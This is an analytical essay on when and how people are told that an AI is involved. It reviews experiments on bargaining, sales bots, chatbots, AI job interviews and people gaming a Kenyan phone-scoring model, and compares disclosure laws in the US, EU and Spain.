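One of the games in Dvorak and colleagues' study doesn't involve generosity. Two players each name one of five planets, and both earn more if they name the same one. People chose the most popular planet 69% of the time with a human and 60% of the time with ChatGPT. The lower rate makes a match less likely if the partner also picks the popular planet. But ChatGPT rarely picked it, so people had good reason to be unsure, and the difference need not reflect prejudice.

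### Who pays for disclosure

If the penalty is prejudice, its harm depends on whether the label reduces total earnings or only shifts them between players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both sides lose the gains from cooperating. In group bargaining, the label mostly moved money from one player to another. Godazgar and colleagues' figures imply that average earnings per person per round were about 81 pence in all-human groups and in groups with one player labeled AI, and 80 pence in groups with two. Groups in which everyone carried the AI label averaged 77 pence, so the label may have reduced total earnings somewhat there. Disclosure didn't prevent deals in Fu and colleagues' experiment either. Pairs of humans failed to agree in 8.5% of rounds, compared with 1.9% for humans facing an AI whose earnings went to nobody.

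If people are reasonably declining to be generous to a program, disclosure deprives the AI's owner of a concession that people meant for a human, while without disclosure the customer loses by making that concession to a program. The owner might be a large company or someone who uses an AI because she bargains badly, and disclosure would reduce what either receives.

### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

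People also change how they bargain when they learn what an AI will do with their decisions. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments in which people accepted or rejected splits in the ultimatum game. Those who believed their choices would train an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when this cost them money.

People who changed their behavior when training an AI continued to do so after the researchers told them the training had ended, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, so Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

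A developer that tells people in advance may therefore collect fairer choices than people usually make. Telling people afterward would avoid this, but they could no longer decide what to teach the AI. Because the change in behavior persisted, a developer also can't assume people will return to their usual behavior once it tells them the training is over.

### After the deal

Suppose a tenant agrees on a rent and then learns that the landlord's agent was an AI. If knowing earlier would only have made her needlessly hostile, not knowing may have helped her get a better deal. But if she conceded something because she thought she was dealing with a person, she lost money. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people's opening offers gave a human 3.5 percentage points more of the surplus than they gave an AI, which would be $35 on a surplus of $1,000.

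If the tenant learns about the AI only afterwards, she can't recover anything unless she can cancel or renegotiate the deal. If she can, later notice works as advance notice for the second negotiation, where the landlord will face whatever penalty he avoided by staying silent in the first. Later notice doesn't help when the parties can't undo what they did, as in a finished round of the prisoner's dilemma. Godazgar and colleagues waited until after the final round to tell their players that everyone was human, when those labeled AI could no longer bargain for a larger share.

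Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask people for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. They suggest that people might instead accept a general policy, much as orchestras agree to hear musicians audition behind a screen.

In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, some participants knew that the other person could hand a decision to ChatGPT, but not whether they had. These participants behaved much as they would with a human, even though they expected others to delegate. A company could therefore say beforehand that an AI may be negotiating and confirm it after the deal. This would let people refuse to take part and might avoid most of the penalty.

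The experiment may make this arrangement look better than it is. Participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding gave one answer for a human and another for the AI, while the others gave a single answer. Giving separate answers may have encouraged people to treat the two differently. Participants also received no feedback between games, so none of them learned that a particular partner had been ChatGPT. If people discovered this several times, they might start treating every unidentified partner as a bot and give the humans among them the worse terms too.

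## Field experiments with customers, job applicants and phone users

A bot that sells by telephone loses most of its sales if customers learn at the start of the call that it is a bot, and fewer if they learn later. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports this result from a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia. Unlike participants in most laboratory experiments, who are paid to stay, these customers were deciding about their own money and could hang up whenever they liked.

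### A sales bot that said what it was

The company offered customers a promotional deal to renew their loans. Luo and colleagues randomly assigned each customer to a proficient employee, an inexperienced employee or a voice bot, and all calls followed a tightly structured script. Some of the bot's customers were never told it was a bot, and others were told before the conversation. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), student coursework on the experiment, describes two later disclosures, one after the conversation and one after the customer had decided.

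The undisclosed bot sold as well as proficient employees and was four times more effective than inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the bot's purchase rate by 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced employees. This fall is relative, so if the undisclosed bot sold to 20 customers in every 100, the disclosed one would sell to about 4.

Later disclosure did less harm to sales. According to Sisodiya, both groups that learned late bought significantly more often than the group that learned before the conversation. This was almost guaranteed for customers who learned only after deciding, because they could not take the bot into account unless the company let them cancel. The result is more informative for customers who learned after the conversation but before deciding, because they could still refuse.

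Purchase rates fit two explanations. The conversation may have shown customers that the bot was competent, in which case delaying the disclosure gave them a fairer view of it. Or customers may have half agreed to buy already and found it awkward to back out. If so, the delay worked like hiding a fee until the last page of an order form.

Customers who knew about the bot from the start were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a bias against machines, since the same bot did well when customers didn't know it was a bot. In the Fox School of Business article *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo said customers were also quite willing to be rude to it. The fall in purchases remained after the researchers accounted for unanswered calls and hang-ups.

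Bias may not be the whole explanation. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Castelo and others in which customers rated a disclosed chatbot's service worse because they took the bot as a sign of cost-cutting. That is an inference about the company, and it may be correct. Someone who never wanted a sales call may also be glad to learn that the caller is a bot, because they can hang up without offending anyone.

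### Why the fall may be smaller now

The persuasion experiments found almost no effect from telling people that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all their participants already knew. A customer who heard a fluent voice on the telephone in 2019 had little reason to suspect a bot, so she learned something new from the disclosure. People who suspect a bot from the first sentence should react less to being told. Consistent with this, customers with experience of AI responded less badly to early disclosure in Luo and colleagues' study. The bot in that study also followed a script, whereas a current voice agent can answer unexpected questions, which might give customers less reason to doubt its knowledge.

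A newer field experiment found a much smaller loss. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. The platform's voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers about available work. When the bot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a bot, the probability that a driver responded fell by about 11%.

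This does not show that people have become seven times more tolerant. The calls date from 2022 or earlier, and responding to a bot is a much smaller step than renewing a loan. Drivers also had a reason to listen, because they could lose a day's work by hanging up, whereas the loan offers were unsolicited. And drivers could judge a load by its route and price without having to trust the caller.

Xu and colleagues also made the bot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words such as "um". Drivers became more likely to respond, talked longer and showed more interest in accepting orders, with gains of roughly 5.6% to 26.9% depending on the measure. A company that has to disclose its bot could use this method to win back some of the lost responses, but one that doesn't disclose could use it to help the bot pass for a person.

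### Before the chat or during it

*The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people ordered from an online shop through a working chatbot. Telling them during the chat that it was a chatbot reduced trust in the firm among people who look down on machines, but telling them before the chat did not.

The conflict with the telephone experiment arises partly because the studies use different labels for similar timing. In De Cicco and colleagues' first study, disclosure "within" the interaction meant that the chatbot's greeting included the words "I am a chatbot". In the telephone experiment, disclosure "before" the conversation also came from the bot, once the customer had picked up. Both notices came at the start of the encounter. De Cicco and colleagues also tested a notice separate from the conversation,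 which the telephone experiment did not.

They suggest that a reminder in mid-conversation brings people's prejudice to mind while they are judging the service, whereas an initial disclaimer is like a cookie notice, which people accept automatically. This is worrying if the notice is meant to inform people, since customers who still trust the service may have accepted what the disclaimer says or may have just clicked past it. A shop that cared only about trust would have no reason to check whether customers had read it.

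In the first study, 160 European participants, with an average age of 22, ordered a pizza from a fictional delivery service. The chatbot worked identically in both groups except for the greeting. Participants who saw "I am a chatbot" trusted the firm less, and as a result liked it less and were less inclined to buy. De Cicco and colleagues report that this effect on trust appeared even among people who already knew they were dealing with an AI. In a second study, the loss of trust disappeared when the chatbot had a warmer manner, which fits the truck drivers' response to a more human voice.

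These results concern trust and intentions, not purchases. Nearly all the participants in the pizza study knew that the service was fictional, and no real meal was at stake. The measure of prejudice, which De Cicco and colleagues call speciesism, is also rather broad. It covers both the belief that non-human agents are inferior in every respect and a simple preference for dealing with humans, which someone can hold because chatbots have wasted their time before.

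### Disclosing the people behind a chatbot

Some customers, conversely, think they are writing to a chatbot when an employee has taken over because the chatbot couldn't handle their request. Gnewuch and colleagues ran a randomized field experiment with real customers and a controlled online experiment to study what happens when a company reveals the employee's involvement.

Customers who learned that employees were involved wrote in a style closer to the one they would use with a person. In the online experiment, a wish to make a good impression explained this change. The chatbot then handled fewer requests by itself, so more went to employees and their workload rose. Customers changed their style whether they learned about the employees before or during the interaction.

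This disclosure changed what people wrote by revealing who else might be reading, without adding any information about the AI. When employers tell applicants that an AI will score them and a person will check the result, any change in the applicants' answers may therefore be partly a response to the person. Similarly, in the experiments on the AI assessment effect, adding a human decision-maker partly reversed the change in people's answers.

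The result also shows the risk of judging a notice by its effect on efficiency. The company wanted the chatbot to handle as many requests as possible, and the notice reduced the number it handled. But some customers may have been glad to reach an employee.

### Job interviews led by an AI

Job applicants react to a disclosed AI very differently from people who answer a sales call. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants knew when the interviewer was an AI. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made every hiring decision, also considering a standardized test.

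About 5% of the applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, so letting people opt out may change which applicants end up in each kind of interview. Some may have chosen the AI because it could interview them at any hour, not because they thought it would treat them better.

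The AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, from about 8.7% of applicants to 9.7%. The share who started work rose by 18%, and the share still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. These figures count everyone assigned to each interviewer, including people who withdrew, so the withdrawals did not cancel the gains.

The last two figures are nearly equal, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as people hired after a human one (1.17 divided by 1.18 is 0.99). The AI interviews led recruiters to hire more people, with no sign that the extra hires left sooner. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI drew more job-relevant information out of applicants, which may explain this result.

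The experiment shows that disclosing an AI interviewer need not ruin recruitment, but not that disclosure has no effect, because no group spoke to an AI without knowing it. It compared an AI interviewer with a human one, so the AI's overall advantage could mask any harm from disclosure. It also provides little evidence about applicants who expect a machine to score them, since people did the scoring.

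The 5% figure probably understates how many applicants disliked the AI, because many will have stayed on the call to avoid losing the job. Customers who hang up on a loan offer don't face that risk. The share of applicants who chose the AI over a human is better evidence of what applicants want, because they could choose a human without giving up the interview.

### Paying phone users to fool an algorithm

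None of these experiments revealed how a score was calculated. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment that did, in Kenya, where lenders commonly decide on small loans by analyzing how applicants use their phones. Borrowers have good reason to game such systems. The paper describes a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's approval patterns, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

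The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that imitated a lender. It recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. In the main part of the experiment, a weekly message offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they were, for example, high-income earners. Other messages offered rewards for appearing intelligent or technically skilled. The payment rose smoothly with the app's estimate, so people earned more even if they raised the estimate only slightly.

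All the participants therefore knew that an algorithm was judging them and what it was meant to detect. The wording in Björkegren and colleagues' appendix also named calls, texts and app use as the evidence. Only some participants saw the formula. One version paid 200 shillings plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and a further 1 for every 10 sent in the evening. These participants also got a calculator that showed what different amounts of each activity would earn them, and they had most of a week to act on this information.

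Participants who knew the goal but not the formula mostly guessed wrong. Under the standard model, people were rated as richer if they made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who knew only the goal of appearing rich did the reverse on average, although the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Across all the goals, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction among participants without the formula, compared with 75.4% among those who had it.

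### How to build a rule that expects gaming

According to the theory of strategic classification, an assessor can allow for gaming if it knows how hard gaming is. To measure this, Björkegren and colleagues spent several weeks paying participants randomly chosen amounts for single activities, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and recording how much their behavior changed.

The model assumes that each further change in behavior is harder than the last. Changing an activity by *d* units costs *cd*²/2, where *c* is higher for activities that are harder to fake. If the rule pays *b* per unit, a person does best to change the activity by *b*/*c*. Measured in US cents, *c* was about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. The standard income rule took away 0.395 cents per text and paid 0.625 cents per call, so the model predicts that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer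 texts a week but make only about one extra call.

Gaming would do no harm if everyone's behavior shifted by the same amount, but some people can change their behavior more easily than others. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th percentile. After gaming, a low text count could mean either a high income or skill at following instructions.

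The gaming-resistant model is designed to be most accurate after people have responded to it. For income, it kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty for texts by nearly three-quarters. It also left out texts received, which are easy to arrange, and used evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change. It is slightly less accurate when people behave honestly, but it loses less accuracy when they game it.

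| | Formula kept secret | Formula revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| **Gaming-resistant model** | $3.71 | $4.13 |

*Typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the goals.*

Revealing the formula raised the standard model's error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard model to a public gaming-resistant one would raise an assessor's error by only 9.3%. (An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, gave 17% and 6%.) The gaming-resistant model's own error was about 11% higher when its formula was public than when it was secret.

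### How much weight the Kenyan figures can bear

The column for secret formulas may matter more to the question of notice than the 23%. In weeks when nobody had a reason to game the algorithm, the standard model's error was $3.66. When people knew that an algorithm was judging them, what it was meant to detect and roughly what data it used, but not its formula, the error was $3.78. The two figures come from somewhat different samples, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Almost all the added error in this experiment came from revealing the formula, so an assessor could have told people everything else in advance with little loss of accuracy.

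I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income or intelligence scores between participants. For those two goals, even without gaming, the formula's error would have been only about 1% smaller than that of paying everybody the same. The formula had little accuracy to lose, so the rise in error must come largely from gaming that moved payments further from the correct amounts. A test that predicts well could lose a different share of its accuracy, so I would not expect the 23% figure to carry over to a job interview.

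 The income goal on its own showed a rise of under 4%, well within chance.

Björkegren and colleagues also got a different result when they repeated the comparison without participants who had earlier earned money for changing the same activities. The standard model's error was $5.12 when the formula was secret and $4.68 when it was public, so revealing the formula appeared to do no harm. The secret-formula figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45, and the check is not conclusive. But it suggests that practice at changing their phone habits may have helped people exploit the formula.

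Few employers could run weeks of paid experiments to measure how hard faking is. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured difficulty (0.30). In simulations, a model built on them still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence. Asking experienced recruiters which answers are easiest to fake might therefore be worth an afternoon's work, though it would not guarantee a better test.

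Companies more often keep the formula secret and retrain the model when it stops working. Each retraining relies on how people behaved under the last version, but their behavior changes again under the new one. In the researchers' simulations, a retrained model came close to the gaming-resistant one after about four rounds and then got worse. At predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained. An assessor that tells people only afterward, and plans to change its test once the criteria leak, could run into the same problem.

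### Whose interest each outcome measures

Unlike most laboratory studies, field experiments show that people leave. Customers cut calls short, drivers ignored the bot and some applicants abandoned their interviews. The Kenyan experiment is the exception, because participants had to accept each week's challenge before they could see it or its formula. It therefore measured gaming among people who had already agreed to take part.

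Advance notice is supposed to let people leave, but a company records their leaving as a loss. Suppose that 20 in 100 customers given the loan offer renew when they don't know about the bot, and 4 when they do. Disclosure saved the other 16 from a bad decision if the loan was expensive, but their distrust of a machine cost them money if it was the cheapest they could get. The fall of 79.7% is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the company would have to follow customers for a year or so and compare what they paid, whether they fell behind and how many wished they had refused.

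The same doubt applies to the late disclosures. Higher sales don't show that customers were content to learn about the bot after the conversation, because a customer can feel fooled and still keep the loan. Gnewuch and colleagues cite research in which customers felt this way when they discovered that a supposed human was a chatbot.

Job starts and retention come closer to measuring what benefits both employers and applicants, since an applicant who takes a job and stays presumably prefers it to the alternatives. But these measures leave out applicants who declined to deal with the AI, and nobody knows whether they found other work. Customers benefit from trusting a firm only if the firm is trustworthy.

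Accuracy, like sales, reflects the assessor's interests, though it looks more neutral. Björkegren and colleagues counted a shilling too much and a shilling too little as equally serious errors, whereas participants would have complained only about being paid too little.

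## What the laws require, and at what moment

A company that loses sales when it discloses a bot has little reason to disclose it voluntarily, so many people will learn about an AI in advance only where a law requires it. Chatbot laws mostly require companies to say at the start of a conversation that the customer is talking to a bot. Laws on assessments require notice beforehand, sometimes with the criteria, and laws on refusals require an explanation afterwards.

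| When people must learn | Law | Applies from | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start of a conversation, or on request** | California's bot law | July 2019 | That it is a bot, if hiding this would help deceive them into a purchase or a vote |
| | Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, narrowed in 2025 | That it is an AI, if they clearly ask |
| | Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | That it is not a human, if they could reasonably think it was |
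| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | That it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| | Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act | January 2027 | That it is an AI |
| **Before an assessment or a job** | Illinois's video-interview law | January 2020 | That an AI may analyze the video, how it works, and the general characteristics it uses |
| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | That the employer will use an automated tool, and which characteristics it assesses |
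| | Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 | October 2026 | Which algorithms affect their working conditions, and by what criteria |
| | California's privacy rules | January 2027 | What data the system uses, what it produces, and how to opt out |
| **After a bad outcome** | US credit and consumer-reporting law | 1970s | The main reasons, or the source of the report |
| | California's SB 947 and related bills | Signed October 2026 | That AI caused a termination, relocation or mass layoff |
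| **At both moments** | EU data-protection law | May 2018 | That the decision is automated, and the logic behind it |
| | Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Before: that the system is in use. After: the part it played |

In the United States, these notices are partly replacing stricter duties. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes states moving from mandatory bias audits to transparency. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to assess the impact of their systems and take care to avoid discrimination, but the legislature repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) explains that the legislature replaced it with notices and individual rights. The people affected now have to find more of the mistakes themselves, so what they learn and when they learn it matter more.

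### At the start of a conversation

California's law prohibits misleading someone online about a bot's artificial identity only when the purpose is to deceive her about the content of the conversation and so get her to buy something or influence her vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A company whose bot made only true statements about a product could argue that it deceived nobody about the content, even if every customer thought the bot was a person. The law also applies only online, so it would not cover a telephone bot like the one that sold loan renewals.

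Maine's law requires a business that uses a chatbot in trade to tell consumers clearly that they are not dealing with a human if a reasonable consumer might think otherwise. The duty applies regardless of the business's intent, but only in trade, so it would not cover a chatbot campaigning for a new tax.

In Utah, a business generally has to disclose its AI only when a customer clearly asks whether she is talking to a person. This doesn't help people who take a chatbot for a human, as many did in the experiment on conspiracy theories, because they have no reason to ask. Licensed professionals must disclose without being asked when they use AI in high-risk conversations, such as those that collect health data and give personal medical advice. Utah also protects any business from penalties if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the conversation, which gives cautious companies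 a reason to disclose early.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops an AI system to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime. The exception for obvious cases makes sense because, in the persuasion experiments, a label changed nothing for people who already knew. However, the developer makes the first judgment about what is obvious, and it may overestimate how much its users notice.

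If an organization uses AI to read people's emotions from biometric data, Article 50 also requires it to inform those people. This requirement might cover a chatbot that adapts its arguments to someone's heart rate, as in the virtual-reality experiment.

Colorado will add a similar rule on January 1, 2027. Operators of conversational AI services will have to tell users that they are interacting with an AI, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Most of the act's other duties concern children and users at risk of suicide.

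None of these laws makes purpose disclosure a general duty. California comes closest, because its law applies only to bots meant to sell something or influence a vote. Yet a company complies by disclosing the bot, without mentioning the sale or the vote. Identity disclosure mattered more in the experiments on bargaining and telephone sales than in those on persuasion, so these laws probably protect people better in deals than against political campaigns. (Separate rules on advertising and campaign spending may still reveal who is paying.)

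### Before an assessment

New York City's law requires employers to give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using an automated tool to assess them. The notice must cover the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, and allow a candidate to request "an alternative selection process or accommodation". On written request, the employer has 30 days to explain what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, unless its website already does so.

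The city's rules weaken both protections. An employer can post the notice on the jobs page of its website, and the ten days run from the posting. If it posts the notice in March, an applicant who first visits the page in June can take the test the same day. The employer must also explain how to request an alternative process, but it doesn't have to provide one. Disability law already gives disabled applicants a right to an accommodation, so for them the notice is mainly a prompt to use it.

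Under Illinois law, before an applicant for a job in the state records a video interview, the employer must tell her that an AI may analyze it, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get her consent. If she refuses, the employer may not use AI to evaluate her, but it doesn't have to offer her another kind of interview. The law also sets no minimum number of days between the notice and the interview. An employer could therefore give the notice and ask for consent on the interview's opening screen, too late for an applicant to arrange a captioner. A good explanation of how the AI works would mention that it first turns speech into text, which D.K. needed to know, but the law doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be.

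California's privacy rules require the fullest notice of the three. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's law. A business must give the notice at or before the point when it collects the personal information that the system will use. The notice has to cover:

- the categories of personal information that affect the output
- the type of output, and whether it is the only factor in the decision
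- what part a human plays
- how to opt out, and how the business decides about people who do
- how to get more information, and that the business may not retaliate

An applicant who reads all this a week ahead could spot a barrier and prepare, but she may not be able to opt out of having AI score her interview. The rules give most people a way to refuse an automated decision. However, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, the duty to offer an opt-out or a human appeal does not apply to a system used solely to assess whether someone can do the job, provided that it works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

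The rules also exempt any business that has annual revenue below about $28 million, handles data on fewer than 100,000 people or households, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Under a Spanish decree in force since October 5, 2026, employers must tell new staff in writing, after hiring them but before they start work, about algorithms that help decide such things as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal. Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, reports from a briefing that the notice must explain the systems' "guidelines, criteria and operating rules". Current staff can ask for the same information, and the employer then has 30 working days to answer. Employers must announce any relevant change by the day it takes effect. Rejected applicants receive no information under this decree because they never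 start the job.

### After a bad outcome

Lenders in the United States have sent adverse-action notices since the 1970s. A lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must give the specific main reasons, such as "length of employment" or "too many recent late payments", or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just cite internal policy or a score that was too low. It doesn't have to explain how much each reason counted or what would have been enough.

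If a company relies on a report from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, it must also name the agency and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors. Employers also need the applicant's written permission before they order such a report. If the report counts against her, they must send her a copy before they reject her.

This notice comes after the assessment but before the decision, so the applicant can't use it to game the assessment but can still point out a mistake before the employer rejects her. An employer that uses AI to assess applicants could do the same by sending an applicant her interview transcript and waiting a week before deciding. Whether the law already requires something like this depends on whether the software's vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency, which applicants and vendors dispute.

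California has approached firing and discipline differently, with SB 947 and related bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 1, 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026), they prohibit employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone, and require notice when AI causes a termination, relocation or mass layoff. A broader bill that would have made employers disclose when they use AI at work died in committee.

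Complying with these measures may free an employer from giving the advance notice required by the state's privacy rules, which apply only when a system makes a decision without real human involvement. Suppose an employer complies with the ban by adding a manager who understands the AI's output, reviews the other evidence and can overrule the AI. The system then falls outside the privacy rules, so the employer doesn't owe its staff advance notice, and a worker may learn about the AI only when she loses her job.

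### Colorado's two-stage notice

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires a short notice before the system is used and a fuller one after a bad outcome, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

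Suppose D.K. had her video interview in Colorado in 2027, and an AI scored it. Before using the score, the employer would have to tell her clearly that an automated system will influence the decision, and how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link next to the interview invitation. The notice doesn't have to explain what the system measures or that it works from a transcript. She would know enough to ask questions, but she would have no right under this act to refuse the AI.

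If the employer rejected her on August 1, it would have until August 31 to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It would also have to tell her how to find out what types of personal data the system used and where they came from, and how to exercise her rights. She could ask for the data, correct factual errors, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

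She could not demand a correction of the score itself, because the right excludes opinions, predictions and scores, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. A transcript that misquotes her looks more like a factual error. Human review might therefore matter more to her than correction. The Senate's version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) requires a reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. For an interview, that should mean watching the recording. But the employer must provide a review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

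The Attorney General adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that set further deadlines. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that an employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. The employer must also confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days, without help from AI. If D.K. asked for a review on August 31 and the 45 days ran from her request, she could wait until October 15 for the result, and by then the employer may well have given the promotion to somebody else.

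In the Senate's version of the act, a health-care provider that uses such a system to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial help can explain the system either in a general notice beforehand or in a notice within 30 days of a refusal. A patient who gets the general notice can check early that the provider has her correct income, but she can't learn from it how her own case was decided.

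Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and most companies first get 60 days to correct a violation. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Staney adds that the rules were not yet final in early December and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold. The Attorney General has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

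### The EU's data-protection rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also has two stages, but requires more at the first. When an organization collects someone's data for a fully automated decision, it must tell her so, give meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely consequences. She can ask for this information again later, and the organization normally has a month to reply. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, she can usually also give her view, contest the result, and demand that a person step in.

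In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on how specific the information given afterward must be. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough because she couldn't understand it.

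The AI Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to tell people that such a system is helping to make a decision about them. After certain harmful decisions, organizations must explain the system's role on request. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone these rules.

### When a human takes part in the decision

Many employers combine an AI score with human judgment. For example, a recruiter might give equal weight to an AI's interview score, the application, and a conversation with the candidate. The laws differ in how much human judgment it takes to remove the duty to disclose.

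In New York City, the employer doesn't have to give notice, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human. California's privacy rules don't apply if the recruiter understands the score, considers the other evidence and has the authority to decide. The GDPR's special rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's highest court has extended them to a credit score on which a lender "draws strongly", but a score that is one factor among three probably isn't covered.

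In Colorado, the employer probably owes notice. The act covers any output that affects the decision more than trivially. Staney explains that under the Attorney General's rules, a score counts as influential if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. A past decision that went against the software also helps.

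In one of the rules' examples, which resembles this recruiter's case, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the AI scores. The rules presume that the scores mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this by documenting the review. An employer with good records may therefore not have to give either notice. But it has to decide about the advance notice before it knows how carefully the recruiter will work, so posting the notice for everyone is safer.

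Involving a human only partly stops applicants from tailoring their answers to an AI. If a law exempts an employer because a human makes the decision, applicants who suspect that an AI is evaluating them may still game the assessment or guess wrongly what it rewards, and the employer has no duty under that law to correct them.

### How much the laws reveal to someone who wants to game a test

None of the advance notices has to include a scoring formula. Colorado's has to disclose only that there is a system, and California's covers the kinds of data the system uses. If hiring tests are like the Kenyan app, which lost accuracy mainly when people saw its formula, complying with either law should not make the tests much less accurate.

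New York's notice tells applicants more that could help them because it covers the characteristics a tool assesses, much like the lists Ingold and colleagues gave their candidates. This disclosure may make the assessment less valid, but it can also correct wrong guesses about what the AI rewards. Spain's decree requires more disclosure, mainly to people who already have the job. They have more time to exploit the rules, but also more opportunity to improve their work, which is usually what a pay formula should encourage.

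Notices after a refusal can be more specific. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) proposed that a company give the principal reasons for a bad outcome, any inferences it drew about the person, and her score. In one example, a tenant pays a larger deposit because a system rated her risk of damaging property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. The department revised the draft before adopting the final rules, but it shows how much a legislature's "plain language description" might come to include.

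The tenant could hardly use that notice to cheat, because she can't easily invent a better rental history, and if she improves her credit score by paying her debts, she has probably become a better tenant. But a job applicant who learned that her interview scored 61 because she gave few examples of teamwork could invent some for the next employer that uses the same software. The risk therefore depends more on how easily people can fake the facts behind the score than on how much the notice reveals. A regulator could require full reasons when a score is based on records, and allow more general ones when it is based on what people say.

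Exemptions for trade secrets may remove some of this information. Colorado's act doesn't require a company to disclose trade secrets, but the insurance publisher IRMI notes that the company must tell the person it has withheld something. The August draft would have required a developer that relied on the exemption to cite its legal authority and still supply enough information to meet its duties. Since individuals can't sue under the act, an applicant who doubts the claim depends on the Attorney General to act. EU law provides a better check, because a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

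Fraud exemptions are less useful to an employer worried about applicants gaming its evaluation. The law firm Seyfarth notes that Colorado's act excludes fraud-prevention activities, including identity checks and legally required monitoring. A bank need not explain how it spots forged documents, but an interview that scores teamwork is not a fraud control, even if some applicants exaggerate. The employer could call the scoring method a trade secret, but that would be harder to argue for a characteristic it already has to disclose to applicants in New York.

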